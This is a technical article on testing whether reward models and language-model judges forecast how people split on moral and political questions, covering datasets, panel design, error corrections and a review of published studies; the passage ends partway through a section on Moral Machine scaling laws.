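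The researchers tested the method on OpinionQA, which contains US survey questions, GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions from several countries, and DICES, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. They measured the distance between predicted and actual answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. These are the distances for the whole population, using the language model Qwen3.5-4B:

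| Training | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| Exact-match reward | 0.182 | 0.225 | 0.129 |
| Vote shares as targets | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| Log-score reward | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| Belief-grouped | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

The belief-grouped model was closest on all three datasets. It also predicted each labelled group best, reducing the average distance by up to 44 percent compared with the next best method. On an evenly split question with two options, a distance of 0.020 means the forecast is off by about 16 to 20 percentage points, depending on the base of the logarithm. Even the best of these models would therefore often miss a narrow majority.

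Training with the exact-match reward made the forecasts much worse. The model earns this reward when it names the option that a randomly drawn person chose, so it does best by always naming the most popular option, as with the reward for judges that match a recorded verdict. The larger model's forecasts worsened more. On OpinionQA, the distance rose from 0.066 to 0.104 for a model with 2 billion parameters, and from 0.060 to 0.182 for the one with 4 billion. The reward caused this, not the training algorithm, GRPO, since the forecasts of judges trained using the same algorithm with the Brier reward improved.

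Training on pooled votes can also make predictions worse for some groups while improving the overall fit. With the smaller model on DICES, using vote shares as targets reduced the distance for the whole population from 0.046 to 0.028, but raised it for the worst-predicted racial group from 0.132 to 0.149. Belief-grouped training reduced the distance for the worst-predicted group to 0.078.

Modelling beliefs may not explain the improvement for the whole population. Predicting the correct overall shares gives the best expected log score with or without beliefs, so in theory the simpler methods should reach the same forecast. Belief-grouped training generated up to 13,600 tokens (pieces of text) per question at each step, compared with about 4,100 for the other reinforcement learning methods. Its final forecast also averages several predictions. A control that averaged as many predictions without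 naming any beliefs would show how much of the gain comes from the extra computation.

The beliefs are also hard to verify. When each person votes once, the data show only how votes split among the labels, and many lists of beliefs can fit that split equally well. The method is biased toward short lists and otherwise relies on which beliefs the language model already rates as plausible. In an artificial test where simulated raters followed known rules, it recovered the rules almost perfectly. For a real painting of a ruined city, it predicted that 41 percent of Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, but 80 percent did. It also attributed a belief that leads to sadness to 37 percent of people, but no annotator chose sadness.

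In all three text datasets, people chose among survey options or rated one conversation at a time. To use the method as a grader, a developer would have to train it on people's votes between two chatbot answers. Those votes may depend less on what a person believes about abortion, for example, than on whether an answer presents both sides.

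## How to test a grader on moral and political questions

Those experiments lacked a large panel of people choosing between the same two answers to a moral or political question. Such a test isn't especially complicated to run, but many of the mistakes that can spoil it happen before anyone computes a score.

A team that wants to know whether a grader's preference probabilities match the choices of US adults could write 200 pairs of answers, 40 each on abortion, gun control, immigration, capital punishment and assisted dying. One pair might respond to a user who asks whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life. Answer A sets out both sides, and answer B argues against it. The team would then compare the grader's forecast for each pair with the votes of a panel.

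### Naming the population

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes survey results from people asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy, so no single forecast could be accurate for all three countries.

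To get samples that resembled the UK and the US, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 300 people in each country through a crowdwork site, matching them to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The samples were still somewhat skewed. The quotas also left out party and religion, so a sample could match the census on all three and still lean towards one side on abortion.

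Survey researchers correct such imbalances with weights, which count some people's votes more than others'. The Pew Research Center publishes a weight for every respondent in its American Trends Panel, along with answers and demographic details, as *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes. Weighting has a price. If $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$, a weighted panel is about as informative as an unweighted one of size

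$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 100 people, half of them weighted 1.5 and half 0.5, that comes to 80.

### What the existing datasets offer

Using votes that have already been collected would be cheaper. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, typically with thousands of respondents per poll, and results for 60 demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, with the share of each country's respondents who gave each answer. Both are good records of opinion on issues, but neither shows which of two chatbot answers people would rather receive.

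PRISM does contain written answers. Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, sometimes after an instruction to raise something controversial, and rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100, so two replies to the same prompt can be compared. But because people wrote their own prompts and the models replied live, each set of replies has only one rater. PRISM can therefore test a grader against individual votes, averaged over many pairs, but it can't show how the public splits on any one pair. It is better suited to studying individuals, which is how *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it.

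Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked many people whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was unsafe. One part of the dataset covers 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the US and India. In the other part, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. *SimBench* (2025) gives the answer options as yes, no and unsure. These panels are large enough to measure how opinion splits, but each reply comes from a different conversation, so two replies can't be treated as rival answers to the same question.

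The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The options do come in pairs, but they are crash outcomes rather than answers to a question.

| Dataset | What people judged | People per item | Written answers to the same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions | Typically thousands | No |
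| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey questions | National samples | No |
| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 1 | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Safety of one reply | 60–70 | No |
| DICES-350 | Safety of one reply | 123, or 104 after filtering | No |
| Moral Machine | Two outcomes of a crash | Varies | No |

General preference datasets aren't suited to this test. The three that Halpern and colleagues used average only 3.5 to 7.6 human votes per pair, and none concentrates on moral questions. So the team has to collect its own votes, though it could take prompts from PRISM and topics from the surveys.

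### Choosing pairs without looking at the votes

The pairs should differ in how evenly people are likely to split. If every pair divided people 50 to 50, a grader that always outputs 0.5 would be perfect and the test would be uninformative. The team therefore mixes pairs that argue opposite sides with pairs that set a balanced answer against a one-sided one. It also keeps the two answers similar in length and layout, since differences in these cause much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data. Kirk and colleagues instructed their models to stay within 50 words partly for this reason.

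A team can use a pilot panel to pick divided pairs and then collect fresh votes to score the grader. Using the same votes for both ruins the test, because some pairs look divided only by chance. A pair with a true vote share of 70 percent splits a panel of ten exactly 5 to 5 about one time in ten. If the team kept only the pairs with 5 to 5 splits and scored against those same votes, a grader that always outputs 0.5 would have no error, whatever the true vote shares were.

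He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in published evaluations of language-model judges. Their data are ratings of software, such as summaries of computer code, but the same statistics apply. On the summaries that three human raters disputed most, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the raters' median score far better than the raters agreed with one another, which made it look superhuman. The researchers then treated one of the human raters as the judge and used only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human judge showed a lead of about the same size, 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4-turbo's lead on those same summaries was 0.26 and 0.30. Selecting items because raters disagree lowers those raters' measured agreement, so a judge whose ratings weren't used in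 the selection looks better by comparison.

### Collecting the votes

Each person should vote without seeing other votes, and the team should randomise which answer appears first. The team should also write down its rule for excluding careless raters before it sees any results. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters in the smaller DICES set, including people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. The team should not exclude anyone merely for disagreeing with the majority, because it is studying that disagreement.

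The response options given to raters can affect which judge looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their work on forced choice, compared ways of picking the best judge from nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. The usual way is to pick the model that agrees best with people's forced choices. The judge picked this way performed as much as 31 percent worse than the one picked by comparing "response sets", the lists of all the options that each rater finds reasonable.

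Forcing raters to choose one answer can change how models rank, because people and models break ties differently. Two raters may both think that a comment could count as toxic or as harmless, yet one always answers "toxic" when forced and the other "not toxic". Their answers then disagree even though their views are the same. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second from last under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets, which record every answer a rater considers reasonable.

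That reversal, though, depends on an assumption about how often a person who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this rate because the existing datasets held only forced choices from people. In an earlier version of the analysis, the ranking flipped once the rate reached 30 percent. The same rate among the judges ranged from 4 to 44 percent, so 30 percent is plausible, but nobody measured it in the human raters.

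They first recommend telling raters in the instructions what to do when they are torn, for example by offering a clearly defined "tie". If that is impossible, they advise collecting response sets. If forced choices have already been collected, they advise collecting both forced choices and response sets on a small subset of items. In their experiments, 100 items rated both ways recovered most of the benefit.

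The imagined team has a reason to keep the forced choice, because a preference probability is a forecast of that choice. The team can then ask each voter, "Would the other answer also have been acceptable?" The forced choices give the vote share, and the added question shows whether most voters in a 60 to 40 split would be content with either answer.

### Getting a probability from the grader

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the usual formula, $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, to convert its scores into the probability that answer A is preferred to answer B. The order of the answers can't affect the result because the model scores each one separately. Other reward models learn to predict ratings from 1 to 5. A one-point gap between ratings doesn't by itself correspond to a particular probability, so those scores need a fitted conversion.

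With a language model as judge, the team can read the probabilities of the symbols "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. The team should also record how much probability went to other outputs. If the judge gives A 0.45, B 0.15 and the remaining 0.40 to refusals and other text, the rescaled forecast for A is 0.75, which doesn't show that the judge often wouldn't answer. Santurkar and colleagues also leave refusals out of the rescaled probabilities and compare them separately.

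The team then swaps the order of the answers and asks the judge again. Suppose that, on the assisted-dying pair, the judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.56 when it comes second. The team scores the average, 0.68, as the judge's forecast. It also reports the 24-point difference, because that is larger than most of the effects the test is meant to detect.

A judge's ratings also vary between repeated runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings of each response from several judges and found that at least one in five differed from the judge's own most frequent rating. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, document the same kind of inconsistency across a range of text-generation tasks. A judge that writes its verdict or probability as text therefore needs several runs per pair.

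The team should word the instruction to the judge in several ways, but every version must ask how likely a randomly chosen US adult is to pick A. "Which answer would most Americans prefer?" asks about the majority instead, and a well-informed judge should be nearly certain which answer the majority prefers even on a 60 to 40 split. "Which answer is better?" doesn't mention Americans. The team may want to test that wording too, because developers often use such prompts in training, but it should report the result separately and not average it in.

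### Fitting a temperature on separate pairs

If the scores are on the wrong scale, the team can correct them with temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that gives the best log score on a set of votes. The set should contain individual votes or vote shares, because fitting to majority labels pushes the grader's probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

The votes used to fit the correction should also come from pairs outside the 200 in the test. A correction fitted to the test votes partly fits their noise, so the error measured on those votes is too low. The effect would be slight for a single temperature, which can't adapt much, but it can be large for more flexible corrections. If the team fitted histogram binning to the test votes and computed ECE with the same bins, the ECE would be zero for any grader. The team therefore writes 50 more pairs, ten per topic, and uses them only for fitting.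 These pairs should have new prompts, because two pairs that share a prompt or an answer are nearly the same pair.

Results from before the scale correction describe the unmodified grader, while those from after it show how well the grader distinguishes close pairs from lopsided ones when its scale is right.

### The error that a perfect grader shows

The team can now compare the grader's forecasts with the votes. The vote share $\hat{v}$ in a panel of $m$ raters is only an estimate of the true share $v$, so even a grader that forecasts $v$ exactly has an average squared error of $v(1-v)/m$. When opinion is evenly split, this error is 0.025 with 10 raters and 0.0025 with 100.

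To subtract the floor, the team must estimate it from the same votes, and the obvious estimate, $\hat{v}(1-\hat{v})/m$, is too small. The reason is that

$$E[\hat{v}(1-\hat{v})] = v - v^2 - \frac{v(1-v)}{m} = \frac{m-1}{m}\,v(1-v).$$

Dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ removes the bias, so the corrected squared error of a forecast $q$ for a pair is

$$(q-\hat{v})^2 - \frac{\hat{v}(1-\hat{v})}{m-1}.$$

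On average this equals $(q-v)^2$, the error the team wants to measure. The formula is the average of $(q - y_i)(q - y_j)$ over every two different voters $i$ and $j$, where $y$ is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. It therefore needs at least two votes per pair, and PRISM has one.

For the assisted-dying pair, seven of ten panel members chose A and the grader's forecast was 0.68. The raw squared error is 0.0004 and the correction is $0.21/9 = 0.0233$, which leaves −0.0229. The result is negative because the forecast landed closer to the panel's share than chance would usually allow. The team must keep negative values when it averages over pairs, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

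### Three graders on the same test

In this example, the true vote share for A is 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 percent, with 40 pairs at each level. A good grader misses every share by 5 points, as often too high as too low. An overconfident grader ranks the pairs perfectly, but its score gaps are three times too large, so it predicts 77 percent when the true share is 60 and 93 percent when it is 70. A third grader always predicts 50 percent. The table gives the expected results, and its last two columns assume unlimited votes.

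| Grader | Raw squared error, 10 raters | Raw squared error, 100 raters | Corrected squared error | ECE, random votes | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.0230 | 0.0023 | 0 | 0 | 0.652 |
| Good | 0.0255 | 0.0048 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.658 |
| Overconfident | 0.0554 | 0.0347 | 0.0324 | 0.16 | 0.772 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.0430 | 0.0223 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.693 |

With ten raters, 90 percent of the good grader's raw error of 0.0255 comes from the panel. Taking the square root of that figure would give a typical error of 16 points, but the grader is typically off by 5.

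The constant grader beats the overconfident one on every measure here, although its scores don't distinguish between answers and the overconfident grader's scores show exactly which pairs are close. Dividing the score gaps by a temperature reveals this difference. A temperature of 3 brings the overconfident grader's error down to zero, but the constant grader's gaps are zero at any temperature, so its error doesn't change.

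ECE also has a floor. If the team sorts its 2,000 votes into ten equal bins, chance alone gives a perfect grader an ECE of nearly 0.03. There is no equally simple formula to subtract, but the team can simulate the floor by repeatedly drawing artificial votes from the grader's own forecasts and computing the ECE each time. The team can then check whether the real ECE is unusually high compared with the simulated ones.

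With ten votes on each of 200 pairs, the good grader's corrected error has a standard error of about 0.0026, which is as large as the error itself. The test can tell the good grader from the constant one but not from a perfect one. A hundred votes per pair reduce the standard error to about 0.0004. With only 2,000 votes in total, collecting two on each of 1,000 pairs would make the standard error nearly three times as large as collecting ten on each of 200. The advice for training is the reverse, because one vote on each of many prompts did well there. Training can average over similar pairs, but measuring the squared error for a pair requires knowing how opinion divides on that particular pair.

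These figures assume different voters for each pair. If the same ten people judged all 200 pairs, having two too many conservatives on the panel would skew the results on every topic. The team would then have to resample people as well as pairs to estimate the uncertainty correctly.

Comparing two graders avoids most of this trouble. The team scores both against the same votes, so the floor is the same for both and cancels when the team subtracts one raw squared error from the other.

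### Breaking the result down by topic and group

An average over five topics can hide the fact that a grader does well on gun control and badly on abortion. But each topic has only 40 pairs, and with ten votes per pair the standard error of the good grader's result rises to about 0.006. Results for groups of people are even less precise because each group casts fewer votes. With five Republican votes per pair, sampling noise alone produces an expected squared error of 0.05 when Republicans are evenly split. In a census-matched sample of 300, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has 30 members, and the standard error of its vote share is about 9 percentage points.

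The team can recruit more people from small groups, as Aroyo and colleagues did when they aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. This makes the groups easy to compare, but the pooled vote share doesn't describe the country unless the team weights the votes. In the filtered DICES panel, for example, 25 of the 104 raters were White, well below the White share of US adults.

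Breaking results down into many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five topics and two parties give ten results, and even if the grader were equally good on all of them, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would differ "significantly" at the 5 percent level. With OpinionQA's 60 groups, at least one false alarm would be nearly certain. He et al. use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences.

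Every political test should include the grader's average signed error on pairs that set a liberal answer against a conservative one, which takes little extra work to compute. For each pair, the team subtracts the liberal answer's vote share from the grader's forecast of that share, then averages the differences, keeping their signs. Chance errors in the votes cancel in this average, so they don't keep it above zero when the forecasts are accurate.

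ECE can miss such a lean completely. For example, suppose a grader adds 10 points to every liberal answer and gives answer A 0.6 in a set of pairs. If A is the liberal answer in half of those pairs, its true share there is 50 percent. In the other half, where A is the conservative answer, its true share is 70 percent. The average true share is 60 percent, which matches the grader's 0.6, so the grader looks perfectly calibrated.

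Computing the same signed average against each party's votes shows whether the grader's forecasts fall midway between the parties or closely match one party's choices.

### What to compare the grader with

A corrected error of 0.0025 means little to most readers without a human standard to compare it with. Many evaluations of judges measure how well the judge agrees with a pooled label, such as the median human rating of each item, and compare that with how well individual humans agree with one another. This comparison favors the judge, because a median of six ratings is much less noisy than one person's rating.

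He and colleagues make the comparison fairer by holding out one rater at a time and measuring that rater's agreement with the median of the others. In one of their datasets, six people rate how well programmers' notes explain why they changed some code. On the half of the notes that people disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while agreement between humans was 0.40. The held-out human scored 0.57, and GPT-4's lead over that score was not statistically significant. The lead fell to 0.03 when one group of raters chose the disputed notes and another scored them. GPT-4 did have a small but significant lead on these notes when it was compared with individual raters without pooling. Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out human on all three datasets, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently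 improve on this.

A single held-out person is too weak a baseline for forecasts of a vote share. In the worked example, using one person's vote, 0 or 1, as the forecast gives an average squared error of 0.23, more than ten times that of always saying 0.5. A small poll is a better baseline. A panel of $k$ people has an error of $0.23/k$, so the good grader is as accurate as a poll of 92 people, the constant one as a poll of 11 or 12, and the overconfident one as a poll of seven. Developers can also use these poll sizes to judge when it would be better just to ask people.

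He and colleagues also propose a summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which random scoring gets 0 and agreement among humans gets 1. It gives more weight to items people agree on. In the dataset of programmers' notes, the most disputed half of the items receives only 17 percent of the weight. This weighting makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise, but on moral questions it would nearly remove the disputed items, which the test is meant to examine.

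### Telling ignorance from division

A grader can forecast near 0.5 either because it has detected an even split or because it can't predict how the votes will split. To tell which, the team takes all pairs with forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55 and computes how widely their true vote shares vary, again subtracting the variation that comes from small panels. The standard deviation around one half is 7 points for the good grader in the example and 14 points for the constant grader, because the constant grader forecasts 0.5 for pairs that split 70 to 30 as well as for pairs that split evenly.

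This works for a group of pairs after the votes are in. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to do it for single items, in order to decide where further human labels would be most useful. The method treats the judge's forecast as if it were a certain number of votes, called its trust, and adds the real votes to it. On the data described below, the fitted trust was about five. For the assisted-dying pair, a forecast of 0.68 with a trust of five, plus seven real votes out of ten, gives

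$$\frac{5 \times 0.68 + 7}{5 + 10} \approx 0.69,$$

with a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. If 70 people out of 100 had chosen A, the estimate would be 0.70 and the standard deviation 4.5 points. More votes shrink the doubt about the vote share. They do nothing to the doubt about what the next person will choose, which stays at roughly 70 to 30.

In general, if $p$ is the unknown vote share, $m$ its current estimate and $y$ the next vote, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

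$$H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a vote is. The first part measures how divided people are, and the second measures uncertainty about how they divide. A judge's probabilities give only the total, so sending the pairs closest to 0.5 to human raters mixes pairs that divide people with pairs where the judge doesn't know how people divide.

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The method's estimate of the model's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the model's actual error and only 0.08 with how unpredictable the die was. The model's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description revealed nothing about the die and 15 when the description was most informative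 and the predictions were almost exact.

The second test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each item. The judge started with between zero and ten human labels per item, and each method chose a tenth of the items to send for more labels. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 83 percent more error than choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, removing 14.3 units of error against 15.0 for estimated ignorance. The method's estimate of the model's trustworthiness was about equal for every item, so its choices depended mostly on the label counts. Lail points out that no public dataset combines large panels with items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge. A panel test on moral and political questions could supply one if it ranged from arguments about abortion, which are common online, to disputes that are rare in a language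 model's training data.

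## What tests on moral and political questions have found

Nobody appears to have published the panel test described above for a reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) came closest by comparing seven open reward models with the answers of US survey respondents.

The survey data were 493 OpinionQA questions whose options have a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", with results for 60 demographic groups. Elle gave each model a question, its list of options and one option as the answer, recorded the reward, and repeated this for every option. The softmax function, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, then turned the rewards into percentages:

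$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}},$$

where $r_c$ is the reward for option $c$. Elle compared these percentages with the shares of people who chose each option. The resulting alignment score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for distributions as far apart as possible.

Elle also tested the models on PRISM. Alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for a Pythia model with 7 billion parameters. Each set of PRISM replies has only one rater, though, so these scores don't show whether a model can predict how a panel would split.

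### Rewards on an arbitrary scale

The alignment score depends heavily on the size of the rewards. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose the four options of a survey question, and a reward model matches these shares exactly. Tripling the model's rewards changes its percentages but not its ranking of the options. The table shows the effect under the distance measure that Elle used for OpinionQA.

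| Rewards | Percentages for the four options | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the public | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1.00 |
| Three times as large | 64, 27, 8, 1 | 0.82 |
| One third as large | 30, 27, 24, 19 | 0.89 |
| Equal for all options | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.83 |

A model that ranks all four options correctly can therefore score lower than one that can't tell them apart.

Bradley-Terry training gives rewards a scale, but only for comparisons like those in the training data. We can't use that scale to interpret a given gap between the rewards for "very good" and "somewhat good" on a survey. The seven models also came from several developers, who used different data and training methods. Elle used the raw rewards without fitting a temperature on separate questions, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.93 may reflect the size of the rewards more than the opinions behind them.

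Elle puts more weight on relative results, on the grounds that reward models with the same rankings have the same effect in training. This is true when a developer keeps the best of several answers, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

For each model, Elle ranked the demographic groups by how closely the model matched them. These rankings were fairly similar across models, with a mean correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). On PRISM the correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

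Elle interprets the similar rankings as a shared social bias, but they could also arise if several models give nearly equal rewards to all options. Such models would all appear to favour groups whose members disagree among themselves, even if the models have no opinions in common. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a model that gives both options 50 percent is 5 points away from a group that splits 55 to 45, and 40 points away from a group that splits 90 to 10. People at the political extremes probably give more one-sided answers, so these models would match them poorly. Adding a model that rewards all options equally to the comparison would show how much of the 0.67 arises this way.

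Elle also tried to steer the models by stating in the prompt whose opinion to represent, for instance with a sentence about the respondent's party or income. Three ways of doing this had only small effects and didn't reliably bring the rewards closer to the named group's opinions. A developer who needs separate forecasts for Democrats and Republicans probably can't get them from these models by changing the prompt.

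The seven models date from about 2023, and Elle ran them in 2024 with a single question format. The rankings held up in a check of other formats on one survey question. The study doesn't show whether current reward models would do better or worse.

### Values that remain from pretraining

A reward model starts out as a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text in a stage called pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model's forecasts depend on which language model it started from, even when the votes it is trained on are the same.

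The researchers tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the others on Meta's Llama 3. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score a long list of possible answers. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. Psychologists had already sorted the words into "agency" words about individual goals, such as freedom and success, and "communion" words about relationships, such as love and family.

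Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and don't just favor certain words regardless of the question. The difference was medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

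To find the source, the researchers examined the underlying language models. Llama was already more likely than Gemma to produce agency words, both after pretraining alone and after further training to follow instructions. The researchers also calculated the reward that would turn one language model into the other. As in direct preference optimisation, this reward comes from the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. They weighted this logarithm so that words neither model would use didn't count. In all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

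The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. On another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank with more data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. At that point, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama one.

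This matters for calibration because the proof that training recovers vote shares assumes unlimited votes. With a limited number, the forecast also depends on where training began. If two graders give different probabilities for the same pair of answers, at most one of them can match the public. The starting point probably has the most influence on moral questions, since general preference datasets contain few of them and so provide little evidence to correct it. Christian and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't compare any score with human votes, so their results can't show whether Llama or Gemma is closer to what people think about freedom and love. One-word answers are also much shorter than the paragraphs that graders usually judge, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several words.

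### Measuring political lean without votes

Other direct tests of reward models on politics measure which side a model favours. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) gave open reward models matched statements from the left and the right, and every model scored the left-leaning ones higher on average. The researchers then trained "truthful" reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, on topics such as everyday facts and science, and excluded explicitly political content. These models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. Their training included no votes on politics, so the lean must have come from somewhere else, possibly pretraining or hidden patterns in the truthfulness data.

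A grader can lean like this and still be well calibrated. If 60 percent of the chosen population prefers the left-leaning statement, the grader should give that statement the higher score, and its error is the difference between its forecast and 60 percent. Calculating that error requires votes from that population.

Newer work mostly uses this approach. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds reward models from written criteria and tests them with 2,000 questions on 25 contested political topics. A language model rates the answers from −3 for liberal to +3 for conservative. Neutral answers and answers with an unclear lean both get a zero, so an average near zero could come from balance or from vagueness.

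*PoliticsBench* (2026) shows why such ratings also need checking. In it, three language models chosen to span the political range judged one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced answer. The models distinguished the three answers well and agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they didn't place the balanced answer at the centre. Judges that agree closely can still share an error, which only outside evidence, such as ratings by people of both parties, could reveal.

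Two further studies are partly relevant. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares the social biases of reward models with their scores on RewardBench, using five models for the main analysis and 27 for the correlation. One of its datasets, Moral Stories, pairs a moral course of action with an immoral one. Its questions therefore have correct answers, so it provides little evidence about questions on which people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) does compare forecasts with the spread of human ratings. Its model predicted several separate clusters of scores more often when raters disagreed strongly. However, the ratings come from HelpSteer2, where people disagree mainly about length and format.

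Few studies have directly tested reward models on divided political questions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links majority labels to overconfidence on hateful and offensive posts on which three annotators disagreed. It hypothesizes that the same link holds for reward models and proposes testing this.

### The same patient every time

The main experiments on moral dilemmas test language models, not reward models. Their results are relevant to language models used as judges, but they don't show how a separately trained reward model would behave.

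*Who Gets the Kidney?* gave language models 14 of the dilemmas that McElfresh and colleagues had given to people. Each model answered the full set 60 times at the default temperature. People picked the less popular patient in 17.3 percent of their answers. The models departed from their usual choice much less often, from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also rarely chose to flip a coin when that was an option.

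Averaging such verdicts would give preference probabilities close to 0 or 1, which are badly overconfident as forecasts of human choices. But the prompts asked who should get the kidney, not how many people would choose each patient. A model that always recommends the same patient might still correctly estimate that a sixth of the public disagrees. The study shows that repeated verdicts are a poor substitute for vote shares, but it doesn't show that the models can't estimate those shares.

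The researchers then tested the models on the kidney cases designed by Boerstler and colleagues, collecting 30 answers from each model per case. When one patient was better on every count, over 90 percent of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models often preferred the patient that the majority of people had not chosen. For example, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited. This is a more serious problem for a grader than overconfidence, because temperature scaling can lower a forecast of 95 percent towards 60 percent but can't move it below 50 percent.

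Training language models on human choices improved their predictions. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four open models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58 percent of the choices correctly before training and 77 percent after. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78 percent, so the language model's general knowledge seems to have added little here.

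The trained models also began to flip coins, but the researchers conclude that they did so in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of the models' coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the people's coin flips. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how well a model predicts each person's decision, which is harder than predicting how many people will flip a coin. Suppose that on each dilemma 30 percent of people flip a coin, and a model flips at random 30 percent of the time. The model matches the public's rate exactly, yet 70 percent of its flips fall on people who chose a patient, and it misses 70 percent of the people who flipped.

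The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Fresh runs on current ones would be cheap, since the human choices already exist.

### Larger models and the Moral Machine

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) provides evidence on whether newer and larger models will solve the problem by themselves. Takemoto tested 75 language-model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. Each model decided whom a self-driving car should spare in 10,000 generated crashes, or in 5,000 if it reasoned at length first.

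The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status and the number of people at risk. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the chance of being spared, on average over all the scenarios. This gives nine numbers for a model and nine for the human participants. The distance between the two sets, $D$, fell with the number of parameters, $S$:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}.$$

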